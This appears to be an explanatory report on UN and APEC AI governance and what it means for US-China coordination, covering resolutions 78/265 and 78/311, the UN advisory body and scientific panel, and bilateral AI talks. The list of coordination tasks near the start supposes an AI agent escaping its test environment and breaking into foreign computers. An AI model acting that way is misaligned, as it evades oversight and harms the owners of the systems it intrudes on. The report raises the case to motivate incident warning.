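# The United Nations and APEC on AI governance, and what they do for US-China coordination

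## What the UN and APEC can decide

The United Nations (UN), founded in 1945, is a political organization to which nearly every state belongs. Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) is a forum where 21 economies around the Pacific discuss trade and investment. The United States and China belong to both, and each body has taken up artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023. Whether either can help the two countries keep advanced AI from doing serious harm while they compete to build it depends first on what that help would involve and what the UN and APEC have the power to do.

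### The work to be shared out

AI safety coordination means joint action by states to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It comes down to five tasks.

- *Shared assessment* is agreement on the facts. Scientists from several countries might sign one report on whether current AI models can help an amateur grow a dangerous virus.
- *Incident warning* is prompt notice that something has gone wrong. If an AI agent in one country escapes its test environment and breaks into computers in another, the first government tells the second within hours.
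- *Common tests* make results comparable. An American and a Chinese laboratory run the same set of hacking exercises on their models, under the same conditions.
- *Agreed limits* are promises about what nobody will do, such as releasing a model that scores above a stated level on those exercises.
- *Verification* is the checking of such promises. Inspectors might visit a data centre to see whether its records match the training runs that the owner declared.

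These tasks require very different things of a government. A shared assessment takes some of its experts' time, while verification requires it to let foreigners inspect buildings whose contents a company treats as trade secrets and a defence ministry may treat as military secrets. The tasks also depend on one another. A limit written as a test score means little until both sides run the same test, and without verification each side has to trust the other to comply.

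The United States and China matter most here because a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable AI systems. If every country except these two accepted a limit, most of those companies could carry on as before. Each of the two governments also has reason to fear that restraint at home would give the other the lead. Other countries still matter because some make the chips or house the data centres, and any of them could suffer from an accident that began elsewhere.

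### What the UN can do

The powers of the UN's organs come from the United Nations Charter, a treaty signed in 1945. Every member has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly may discuss anything within the Charter's scope, including disarmament, and make recommendations to governments. However, it may not make recommendations on a dispute or situation that the Security Council is dealing with unless the Council asks it to. Because the Assembly mainly makes recommendations, most of its resolutions are not legally binding. Recommendations on peace and security and budget decisions need two thirds of the members present and voting, while most other questions need a simple majority. The Assembly often adopts texts by consensus, without a vote, which means that no member objected but not necessarily that every member supports the whole text.

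The war in Ukraine shows how much a recommendation can achieve. On 2 March 2022 the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to deplore Russia's aggression and demand a complete withdrawal. APEC's leaders repeated those figures in their 2022 declaration. The vote recorded how few governments would openly side with Moscow, but it gave nobody the means to make Russia leave, and the war was still going on in November 2026.

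The Assembly decides the UN's own affairs. It approves the budget, divides the expenses among the members and may create any subsidiary bodies it thinks necessary, and no country has a veto over these decisions. A large enough majority can therefore set up and fund a body on AI even if the United States or China objects. In 2025 the Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. But the Assembly cannot order a state to open its laboratories to such a body. The Charter also bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, and a government could argue that this covers its rules for its own AI companies.

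The UN is also limited by what its members pay. A member that falls two full years behind in its contributions can lose its vote in the Assembly, but the Assembly has no way to collect the debt. Governments can also withdraw from particular bodies. The Vietnamese news site VietNamNet reports in *Liên Hợp Quốc lên phương án ứng phó nguy cơ khuyết ghế* (2026) that in January 2026 President Trump told US agencies to stop taking part in or funding 31 UN organizations, as far as the law allowed.

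The fifteen-member Security Council is the UN organ that can bind states, because all UN members agree under the United Nations Charter to carry out its decisions. If the Council finds a threat to the peace, it may order states to cut economic relations or communications with a country, and if that fails, it may authorize force. The Charter does not define such a threat, and nothing in its wording would stop the Council from treating a dangerous AI system as one. Article 26 also requires the Council to draw up plans for regulating armaments, though it can only submit those plans to UN members.

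The obstacle is the Security Council's voting rule. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can block it by voting against it. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. Procedural decisions also need nine votes but cannot be vetoed, so a permanent member can block a decision more easily than a discussion. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. The Council could therefore impose an AI rule on the rest of the world if the five permanent members agreed and four elected members joined them, but it could not impose one on the United States or China unless that country let it pass. The other members cannot remove the veto by amending the Charter, because an amendment takes effect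 only once all five permanent members have ratified it.

In late 2026 the veto was delaying the choice of the next UN Secretary-General. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the Council's recommendation, and António Guterres's term was to end on 31 December. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) gave the leaked result of a secret trial ballot on 30 November. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had eleven votes in favour, two more than she needed, but the four against her included two from permanent members, which hold vetoes. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* reported that in the first days of December the Council still had no candidate to recommend, and the American ambassador was talking of "contingency plans".

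The next Secretary-General will have little formal authority. The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff, carries out tasks that the other organs assign and may not take instructions from any government. The office's one political power comes from Article 99 of the Charter, which lets the Secretary-General bring to the Security Council's attention any matter that, in his opinion, may threaten international peace and security. A Secretary-General could use this power to raise AI with the Council, and could also commission reports, bring people together and point out dangers that governments would rather not mention.

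The UN's specialized agencies include the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, the UN's organization for education, science and culture. Each has its own treaty and its own members, so a state can leave one and remain in the UN. The UN can recommend how the agencies should coordinate their work, and the General Assembly examines their administrative budgets, but the UN does not direct them. The agencies are useful for technical matters such as standards and training. A new agency for AI would also need its own treaty. The UN could start the negotiations, but the treaty would bind only the states that chose to join.

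### What APEC can do

APEC's members never gave it powers of this sort. In the 1991 Seoul declaration, its ministers based their cooperation on open dialogue and consensus, "with equal respect for the views of all participants", and APEC has worked that way since. APEC says that, unlike the World Trade Organization, it places no treaty obligations on its participants, who make their commitments voluntarily. Any member can keep a sentence out of a text by objecting, and members that accept the sentence have no legal duty to act on it.

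APEC's *How we work* describes several layers of meetings. The leaders meet once a year. Below them, the foreign and trade ministers hold a joint meeting, and other ministers meet by subject, such as finance, energy, education, transport and small business. Senior officials meet several times a year to oversee four main committees and many working groups, where most of the practical cooperation happens. Much of that is capacity-building, which in AI means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power, data and institutions to use and govern the technology. Members contribute only 5 million US dollars a year in total to the central budget, about 240,000 each on average, which has to cover both the secretariat in Singapore and a range of projects. Members pay for much of the rest themselves.

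The yearly host has unusual influence because APEC is so loosely structured. It chairs the senior officials' meetings and proposes what the year should produce. China was the host in 2026. In February its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for a "clear and substantive outcome document" from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, speaking at the opening session in Guangzhou, as Shenzhen Daily reported in *Chinese FM introduces key tasks of APEC China 2026* (2026). By August, China's proposals included outcomes on a Pacific free trade area, connectivity and AI, according to APEC (2026). In 2025, when South Korea was the host, the leaders adopted the APEC AI Initiative, a programme for 2026 to 2030.

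A host still needs the consent of every other member. At Gyeongju in 2025, members including the United States and China disagreed over wording for so long that officials did not finish the joint declaration until six hours before South Korea's president announced it, the Korean newspaper Financial News (2025) reported. The 2018 leaders' meeting ended without any joint text, the Paraguayan daily ABC Color noted when the Shenzhen meeting ended. A host's influence also passes to the next chair. Vietnam follows China in 2027, and then Mexico, Singapore, Japan, Chile, Papua New Guinea and Peru, with neither the United States nor China among them, according to City News Service in *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026).

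### Why economies, and why so little security

APEC calls its participants "member economies", which lets them meet with Taiwan without taking a position on whether it is a state. Taiwan takes part as "Chinese Taipei" and Hong Kong as "Hong Kong, China", and APEC lists both as members alongside the People's Republic of China. The arrangement dates from 1991. A message from that year in the files of the FCO, Britain's foreign ministry, describes a South Korean official announcing that members had agreed to admit all three together. He was speaking at a meeting in Kyongju (also spelled Gyeongju), where APEC's leaders met in 2025. APEC's ministers had already prepared for the agreement in a statement, preserved in the same files, that referred to the "three economies" and called APEC a "non-formal forum". At the UN, Beijing has held China's seat since 1971, and Taiwan has none. The difference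 matters for AI because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

Calling members "economies" avoids the question of Taiwan's status as long as APEC discusses only economics. Talk of military threats in the Pacific would soon reach the Taiwan Strait and raise that question. APEC states in the introduction to its work that it "does not deal with geopolitical issues", and no defence ministers meet under its name. The need for consensus also makes it harder to take up military issues, since the United States, China and Russia are all members and any of them can refuse a text.

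APEC can take up security subjects that affect the economy. Its leaders' Bangkok declaration of November 2022 says that most members strongly condemned the war in Ukraine and notes that there were "other views". It states that "APEC is not the forum to resolve security issues", but acknowledges in the same sentence that these issues can have significant consequences for the global economy. In the Shenzhen Outlook, their joint text of November 2026, the leaders pledged to protect power grids, pipelines and undersea cables and to fight online scams and data breaches, City News Service reported. An AI risk is easier to raise in APEC as a danger to commerce than as a danger to peace.

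### How two rivals can use a forum

The United States and China can talk without the UN or APEC. A bilateral channel needs only two governments to agree, and it is quicker and more private, which suits incident warnings and anything involving secrets. But it commits no other government, and either side can close it when relations worsen. APEC, a regional forum, also includes Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Taiwan, but not India, Britain or any EU country. The UN is open to all states, so those that build no frontier AI but may be harmed by it can be heard. But its texts must also satisfy governments whose most pressing interest in AI may be getting access to it.

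Two rivals can use such a forum to negotiate with each other. Their diplomats work on the forum's text at its meetings, and the result is issued in the forum's name, as it was after the long argument over wording at Gyeongju. The compromise can be easier for either rival to accept because it belongs to all the members, but the other members have to accept it too.

They can also *meet on its sidelines*. A summit brings presidents to the same city on a fixed date, and they can discuss matters unrelated to the host organization. On 19 November 2026, during the APEC meeting in Shenzhen, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin held what CNA, in *Xi, Trump and Putin hold unprecedented trilateral talks* (2026), called the first three-way talks between leaders of their countries. They discussed nuclear weapons and Ukraine, which APEC itself avoids. Trump also met Xi alone that day. According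 to The Straits Times, in *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), the two had already had two substantial meetings that year. How much credit a forum deserves for a deal made on its sidelines is debatable. It provides a date and a reason to travel, but the other members have no part in the terms, and the forum's staff have no mandate to follow them up.

The remaining use is *drawing third countries in*. Two governments that have reached an agreement may want others to accept it too, because a limit on AI is less effective if a company can move its work to a country that never agreed to it. They can propose it to the Assembly as a draft resolution, or to APEC as a line in the leaders' text. But either rival can also seek third countries' support against the other, by collecting votes, sponsors or signatures for its own version of the rules. The procedure looks the same in both cases,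 but only in the first do both rivals put their names to the text.

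## The UN takes up AI, 2023-2024

### The Security Council's first meeting on AI

On 18 July 2023, less than eight months after the release of ChatGPT, the Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI. Britain, which held the Council's presidency that month, made the meeting one of the main events of its term, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council. The members made speeches but took no decision. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), shows where the American and Chinese governments stood before either had proposed a UN text of its own.

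António Guterres, the Secretary-General, welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN entity to help govern AI. He named three bodies it could be modeled on, without choosing between them: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets air safety standards; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science. He said AI would be hard to govern because powerful models were already available to the public, private companies led the field, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could cross borders almost without trace. As a first step, he would convene an advisory board to report on the options by the end of the year. He also asked governments to agree that humans must always keep control of nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese presidents reached an understanding on that point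 in November 2024.

Two outside experts briefed the Council. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, said there were no standards or even best practices for testing frontier systems for misuse and safety. As a result, he said, companies knew much more about their models than the governments meant to oversee them. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, giving his personal view, warned that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. He proposed that the Council set up a working group on AI, where experts might agree more easily than diplomats.

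Jeffrey DeLaurentis, speaking for the United States, spent much of his statement on domestic measures, including a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. He also promoted an American declaration on the military use of AI, which would place such systems under a human chain of command, and invited every UN member to endorse it. He welcomed further discussion in the Council, including on "when and how to take action" against governments or other groups that misused AI to undermine peace. He did not discuss the idea of a new UN entity. He said that no member state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people", which Beijing could easily read as aimed at China.

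The Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a central coordinating role for the UN and went further than DeLaurentis on safety. He wanted the international community to set up mechanisms to warn of risks and respond to them, and he said that people must be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". He also said leading technology companies should avoid developing technologies that might have serious negative consequences. But he accused "certain developed countries" of forming exclusive clubs and maliciously obstructing other countries' technological development in pursuit of hegemony. Nine months earlier, the United States had restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

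Both governments wanted AI to be safe and were willing to discuss it at the UN, but they disagreed about whose behaviour was the problem. DeLaurentis was concerned about governments that use AI to repress people, and Zhang about governments that withhold technology from others.

Brazil's ambassador objected to the venue, arguing that AI was mostly a civilian technology, that it was premature to treat it mainly as a matter of peace and security, and that the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, was the better place for a long-term discussion. The Assembly produced the UN's main texts on AI over the next fourteen months. Negotiators there did not face a veto, but they could only make recommendations.

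### China's Global AI Governance Initiative

China was the first of the two powers to put a general programme for governing AI before the UN. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Zhang (2023) sent the text to Guterres with *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* and asked him to circulate it as a General Assembly document. Any member can request this without a vote, so the Initiative received a UN document number without UN endorsement.

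It is less than two pages long. Some passages, such as those on privacy, discrimination and ethics, resemble almost any government's AI principles. Five clauses matter more for relations with the United States.

*Sovereignty.* China says countries that supply AI products and services abroad should respect their customers' sovereignty and strictly obey their laws. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs and "social systems". This offers some protection to a small country that buys its AI from abroad. It also implies that a foreign chatbot must follow the host government's censorship rules, since those are local law. The clause does not restrict how a government uses AI on its own citizens, which is the conduct DeLaurentis had objected to in July. On safety, states could build on the opposition to political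 manipulation to agree a real limit, but the stress on sovereignty also supports the argument that inspectors would intrude on domestic jurisdiction.

China proposes that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It connects this with sharing knowledge and making AI technologies available on open-source terms. The principle appeals to most UN members, which have no frontier AI and want it. It is hard to reconcile with any limit that lets the current leaders keep what they have and stops others from catching up, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did for five nuclear powers. A limit that also bound the leaders would be easier to reconcile with it. Open release is a separate difficulty because once a company has published the numbers that make up a trained model, nobody can recall them if the model turns out to be dangerous.

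China opposes "drawing ideological lines" and forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. It also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a UN phrase for sanctions and similar restrictions that a state imposes without the Security Council's authority. The obvious target is the American chip controls, which Washington had tightened on 17 October, as the forum opened. These controls matter for safety as well as commerce. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of advanced chips, so controlling their sale is one of the few ways to enforce a limit on a country that refuses to accept it. China was asking the United States to give up this means of enforcement and did not propose another.

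China's Initiative calls for a testing and assessment system based on levels of risk, with different rules for each level. It also calls on developers to keep AI under human control at all times and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. This is the part of the Initiative closest to AI safety coordination, but it does not specify who would set the levels, who would run the tests or whether anyone abroad would see the results. Either an international testing regime or a set of unrelated national ones would satisfy it.

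China supports discussions within the UN framework on establishing "an international institution to govern AI", with a greater say for developing countries. This was more than the United States had offered in the Security Council. But China did not describe the institution's powers, and another clause of its proposal calls for a gradual approach, decisions by consensus and "full respect" for differences in national policy. Those terms would let either China or the United States block anything the institution tried to do.

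Only one sentence covers military AI, and it calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to develop and use it prudently and responsibly.

### The American resolution: 78/265

In November 2023, during the APEC meetings in California, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. In March 2024 the United States brought a draft resolution to the UN General Assembly, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which became resolution 78/265.

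The number of states sponsoring the draft more than doubled in ten days. The draft of 11 March listed 55 sponsors, including Britain, Japan, Brazil, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not China or India. When the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, spoke to the press on 14 March, she still counted 54 co-sponsors besides the United States (United Nations, 2024). On 21 March, just before the Assembly acted, a UN official named dozens more, including China and India. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) put the final number at 123 besides the United States.

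The UN General Assembly adopted the draft in a few seconds, without a vote. According to the record of that day, *63rd plenary meeting* (2024), the president asked whether he could take it that the Assembly decided to adopt the draft, and nobody objected.

Thomas-Greenfield said that her diplomats had consulted more than 120 countries over several months, and the resolution reflects this. Its full title ends in "for sustainable development", and much of the text concerns helping poorer countries get connected, train people and obtain computing power. A long definition in the preamble limits the resolution to "the non-military domain".

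On safety, the Assembly encouraged governments to promote several measures:

- testing and evaluation of AI systems for risks before deployment, by methods that work across borders;
- ways for users and outsiders to report vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents after a system's release;
- investment in safeguards, including physical security;
- more information-sharing, "on mutually agreed terms", about the risks of AI systems, including advanced ones.

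The list covers a reasonable set of subjects for AI safety coordination but assigns nobody to work on them. The passage on testing does not name a body to write the tests. The passage on incidents covers reports from users and third parties so that someone can fix the fault, and it would not require a government that learned of an escaped AI agent to contact another government. The opening sentence also leaves governments to act on the whole list "where appropriate" and in line with their national priorities.

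The firmest language in Resolution 78/265 is about human rights. The Assembly called on all states to refrain from using, or stop using, AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. This comes close to an agreed limit, and China endorsed it. But the Assembly did not specify which systems it meant, so each government can decide that its own are acceptable. The resolution lists discrimination, damage to privacy and information, accidents and malicious actors among the dangers of AI. It does not mention biological weapons or loss of human control, which Clark and Zeng had raised in the Security Council eight months earlier.

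### The Chinese resolution: 78/311

On 1 July, the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), also without a vote. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation* (Li, 2024), an article in a Chinese state newspaper. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) reported that China had held four rounds of consultations with other members.

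This resolution is almost entirely about development. The Assembly encouraged richer countries, and developing countries able to help, to offer training, technical assistance, joint laboratories and technology transfer. It asked the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties developing countries face in building AI capacity. The resolution "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes", a more explicit exclusion than the one in the American text.

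The text contains little on safety. The Assembly repeated that AI systems should be "safe, secure and trustworthy", warned in general terms about malicious use and a lack of safeguards, and noted that open models bring potential risks as well as benefits. The text mentions testing only in a list of the stages of an AI system's life, and it does not mention incidents.

Li wrote that the resolution embodies the core principles of the Global AI Governance Initiative. That holds for the parts about development, but the sharper political demands are missing or much weaker:

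| Subject | China's Initiative, October 2023 | Resolution 78/311, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI | Equal rights to develop and use it | "Equal opportunities", while respecting intellectual property |
| Trade restrictions | Opposition to exclusive groups, supply-chain disruption and "unilateral coercive measures" | A call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" |
| Testing | A system based on levels of risk | No provision |
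| The UN | Discussions on an institution to govern AI | A central role in "international development cooperation" |

Zhang had told the Security Council that China supported the UN's central coordinating role in AI governance. Resolution 78/311 keeps the phrase "central and coordinating role" but applies it to development aid (last row), where no large power would find it threatening. The complaint about export controls may survive only in one sentence of the preamble, where the Assembly noted with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hinder AI innovation. Washington could easily accept that sentence, since it does not regard its export controls as illegal.

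### How much the two powers agreed

China co-sponsored the American resolution, and the United States supported the Chinese one, Lederer (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*. The two agreed on little else at the UN at the time, but their support for each other's resolutions does not necessarily mean they held a common position on AI.

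Chinese diplomats reaffirmed the American resolution, 78/265, in the preamble of their own and borrowed its definition of trustworthy AI, including its reference to "full respect, promotion and protection of human rights". They could have ignored the American text or written a rival definition. Both governments also agreed that the UN should help close the gap between countries with AI and countries without it. China's sponsorship of the American resolution in March was a deliberate gesture, since a state can let a text pass without sponsoring it.

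Neither resolution, however, obliges a country to spend money or change a law. Where the wording might have imposed a burden, the negotiators qualified it. The best example is technology transfer, which developing countries want and China promotes, while the United States has spent years trying to keep its most advanced chips out of Chinese hands. Both resolutions say that transfer takes place "on mutually agreed terms", and Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly in March that her government understood this to mean on a voluntary basis. That interpretation allowed the United States to support technology transfer at the UN while continuing to refuse export licences.

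The General Assembly often adopts texts by consensus when they have no enforcement or budget, so adoption without a vote adds little weight to China's resolution. On the same day, the Assembly also adopted without a vote resolutions on the Kiswahili language, conjoined twins and fair play in sport, according to the United Nations' *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide, Speakers in General Assembly Call for*.

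Neither resolution required the American or Chinese government to do anything differently. An American laboratory could still train the same model, a Chinese one could still release the same weights, and neither government had to notify the other if something went wrong. Both resolutions left out chip exports and military AI, the subjects on which the two governments were really at odds. Including them would probably have prevented consensus.

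Both governments wanted the support of developing countries, and this explains the shape of the two texts better than a shared view of risk does. The Americans presented a safety agenda in the language of development, while the Chinese wrote almost entirely about development. Developing countries did not have to choose between them. Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were early sponsors of both drafts in the UN General Assembly. Zambia later co-hosted a high-level meeting on AI capacity-building with China (UN Web TV, *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*).

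The resolutions still have some value, because diplomats reuse agreed language to avoid arguing over it again. After July 2024, they had a definition of trustworthy AI and a few lines on testing that both the United States and China had accepted. They also had a limit on scope, the exclusion of military AI, that both countries had found convenient.

### The High-level Advisory Body

While the diplomats negotiated, Guterres's advisory board was considering what kind of institution AI needs, a question he had left open in the Security Council. He had appointed the board, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, in October 2023. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a Spanish government official responsible for AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Other members included Zeng and Mira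 Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI. Because members served in a personal capacity, people from the American and Chinese AI communities could work on one text without speaking for their governments, but their agreement did not commit any government to anything.

The body published an interim report in December 2023 and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. One of its main arguments for doing more through the UN was that existing initiatives left out many countries. It examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, such as those of the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found that seven countries, including the United States, belonged to all of them, while 118 belonged to none. This does not show that the UN would do the work better, since a small group may agree faster and on more. But most of the small groups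 left out China, which is a serious gap for limits on frontier AI.

The report has seven recommendations:

1. An international scientific panel would report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks.
2. Governments and others would hold a policy dialogue twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings.
3. An exchange would bring together the organizations that write technical standards for AI.
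4. A network of training centres would help countries build up their skills.
5. A global fund would help pay for computing power, data and training where these are lacking.
6. A framework would set common principles for the use of data in AI.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would connect all this work and advise the Secretary-General.

Two of these, the panel and the dialogue, bear directly on AI safety coordination. The panel would provide a shared assessment. The body suggested that governments also use the dialogue to voluntarily report serious AI incidents that had stretched or overwhelmed their agencies. The dialogue would meet twice a year, far too rarely to warn of an attack in progress, but it might help governments learn from one afterwards. The standards exchange could in time support common tests. Nothing on the list would set limits on frontier AI or verify compliance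 with them.

The body considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one at that stage. One reason was that governments and experts still disagreed about how serious the risks were and how soon they might arrive, and a panel could narrow that disagreement before anyone designed an inspectorate. The body also preferred to connect existing institutions and fill the gaps between them before adding a large new one. It wrote that states might need a stronger institution with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

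The members saw a weakness in this plan. AI develops quickly and is hard to see into, so a government that waits for a clear threat may respond too late. They answered that regular scientific assessment and policy talks would keep the world from being taken by surprise. That might work if governments could act soon after a warning, but the treaty needed for a new agency would probably take years to negotiate. The plan was still realistic, given the obstacles to copying the nuclear model. Guterres had pointed out in July 2023 that AI can move between countries with hardly a trace. Nobody had yet shown what an AI inspector would count, and neither the United States nor China had offered to admit one.

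### The Global Digital Compact

The Assembly acted on the first two recommendations three days after the final report came out. On 22 September 2024, world leaders meeting in New York adopted the Pact for the Future, a political declaration with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. Diplomats had been negotiating the Compact for months, with the body's interim report available to them.

Russia proposed a last-minute amendment to restate the Charter's bar on UN intervention in domestic matters. The Republic of the Congo, on behalf of the African states, moved that the Assembly not consider it, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote, and neither the United States nor China objected.

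In the Compact, the member states committed to establishing an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI within the UN, with balanced geographical representation, to assess the technology's risks, opportunities and effects. They also committed to starting a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to governments and other interested groups, alongside existing UN meetings. For the global fund, they only asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options.

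Anyone can check whether states kept these commitments, unlike the ones in 78/265 and 78/311. A government can claim to have promoted safe AI "where appropriate" whatever it does, but others can see whether a panel has been set up. The Compact left open how many experts would sit on the panel, who would choose them and what they could investigate. States took up those questions in a further round of negotiations in the Assembly, which finished in August 2025, seven months into Donald Trump's second term.

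## US-China AI agreements at the APEC summits of 2023 and 2024

While diplomats at the UN were drafting texts on AI for all its members, the American and Chinese presidents reached two agreements of their own, each in the week of an APEC summit. At Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. In Lima a year later, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. APEC's other 19 members had no part in either agreement.

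### Woodside, November 2023

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, during the APEC summit in San Francisco. They had not met or spoken since a summit in Bali the previous November, according to Semafor's *Biden, Xi meeting yields new cooperation*. Relations were so poor that one of the main results was a promise to resume talks between senior military officers.

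Each government published its own summary, or readout, of the meeting. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, in which the purpose of the talks is to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists "government talks on AI" among several areas of cooperation and does not mention risk or safety. It does report Xi's complaint that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests".

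The two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, called the result a "modest deliverable" and noted that neither government had publicly explained what form the talks would take or what they would cover.

### One round of talks in Geneva

The first round took six months to arrange and was held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which included officials from the Commerce Department, which runs the controls on chip exports. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the ministries responsible for science, industry and economic planning, as well as the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

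Both sides explained their views on the risks of AI and what they were doing about them. The Americans stressed that AI should be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", a phrase from the UN resolution the US had sponsored two months earlier. They also objected to the misuse of AI, including by China, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The Chinese delegation wanted the UN to lead in governing AI and protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The newsletter Geopolitechs, which translated the Chinese readout, reported "very limited consensus" and no material outcome.

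Neither government had promised more from the Geneva meeting. Beforehand, an American official told reporters that the two countries were competing to shape the rules on AI but hoped to find some that could be "embraced by all countries", according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. But the Chinese called Geneva the first meeting of a dialogue, which implied a second. No second meeting took place before Biden left office in January 2025, and the two governments did not agree to resume the talks until May 2026.

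Ryan Hass, a former American official now at the Brookings Institution, blames poor preparation. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the meeting "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. The Woodside readouts already showed this difference, which supports his account.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that the discussion drifted into politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The published lists of delegates only partly fit this account, since China's science and industry ministries took part and the two leading Americans held posts in national security and diplomacy. MacCarthy and Schonander also say that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, but neither government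 mentioned these uses in its summary.

A third explanation is that the dispute over chips would have undermined the talks whatever their agenda. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, blamed Washington's "obsession" with treating AI as a field of competition. Manoj Harjani, a Singaporean analyst, made the point more neutrally in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024). He expected export controls to remain contentious because governments cannot fully separate talks on AI from the rest of their relationship. He also warned that Donald Trump might suspend the talks if he won the election that November.

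Better preparation could have produced an agreed agenda, perhaps one that left out chips. But it would not have given the Chinese what they were asking for, because the Biden administration saw the chip controls as a matter of national security and did not intend to trade them for progress on AI safety. Beijing also had reason to wait for the result of the US election, which was six months away.

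### What the presidents affirmed in Lima

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump's election victory. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters afterwards that the two countries had jointly stated for the first time that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

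The two governments issued no joint document, so the wording comes from the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and two texts from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The main Chinese readout is *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). A few hours later the ministry added a fuller account by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

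| Subject | American readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk and safety | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Nothing | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| Cooperation | "improve [...] international cooperation" | "enhance international cooperation" | "enhance international cooperation" |
| Nuclear weapons | "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision" to use them | "stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision" to use them | "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision" to use them |
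| Military AI | Consider the risks "carefully" and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing | "Seriously" consider the risks and adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

The nuclear wording is the same in all three texts apart from one verb, which suggests that officials had settled it beforehand. Sullivan had told reporters that the American readout would present it as an agreement. In the published readout, the presidents affirm a need, which is weaker than agreeing to do something.

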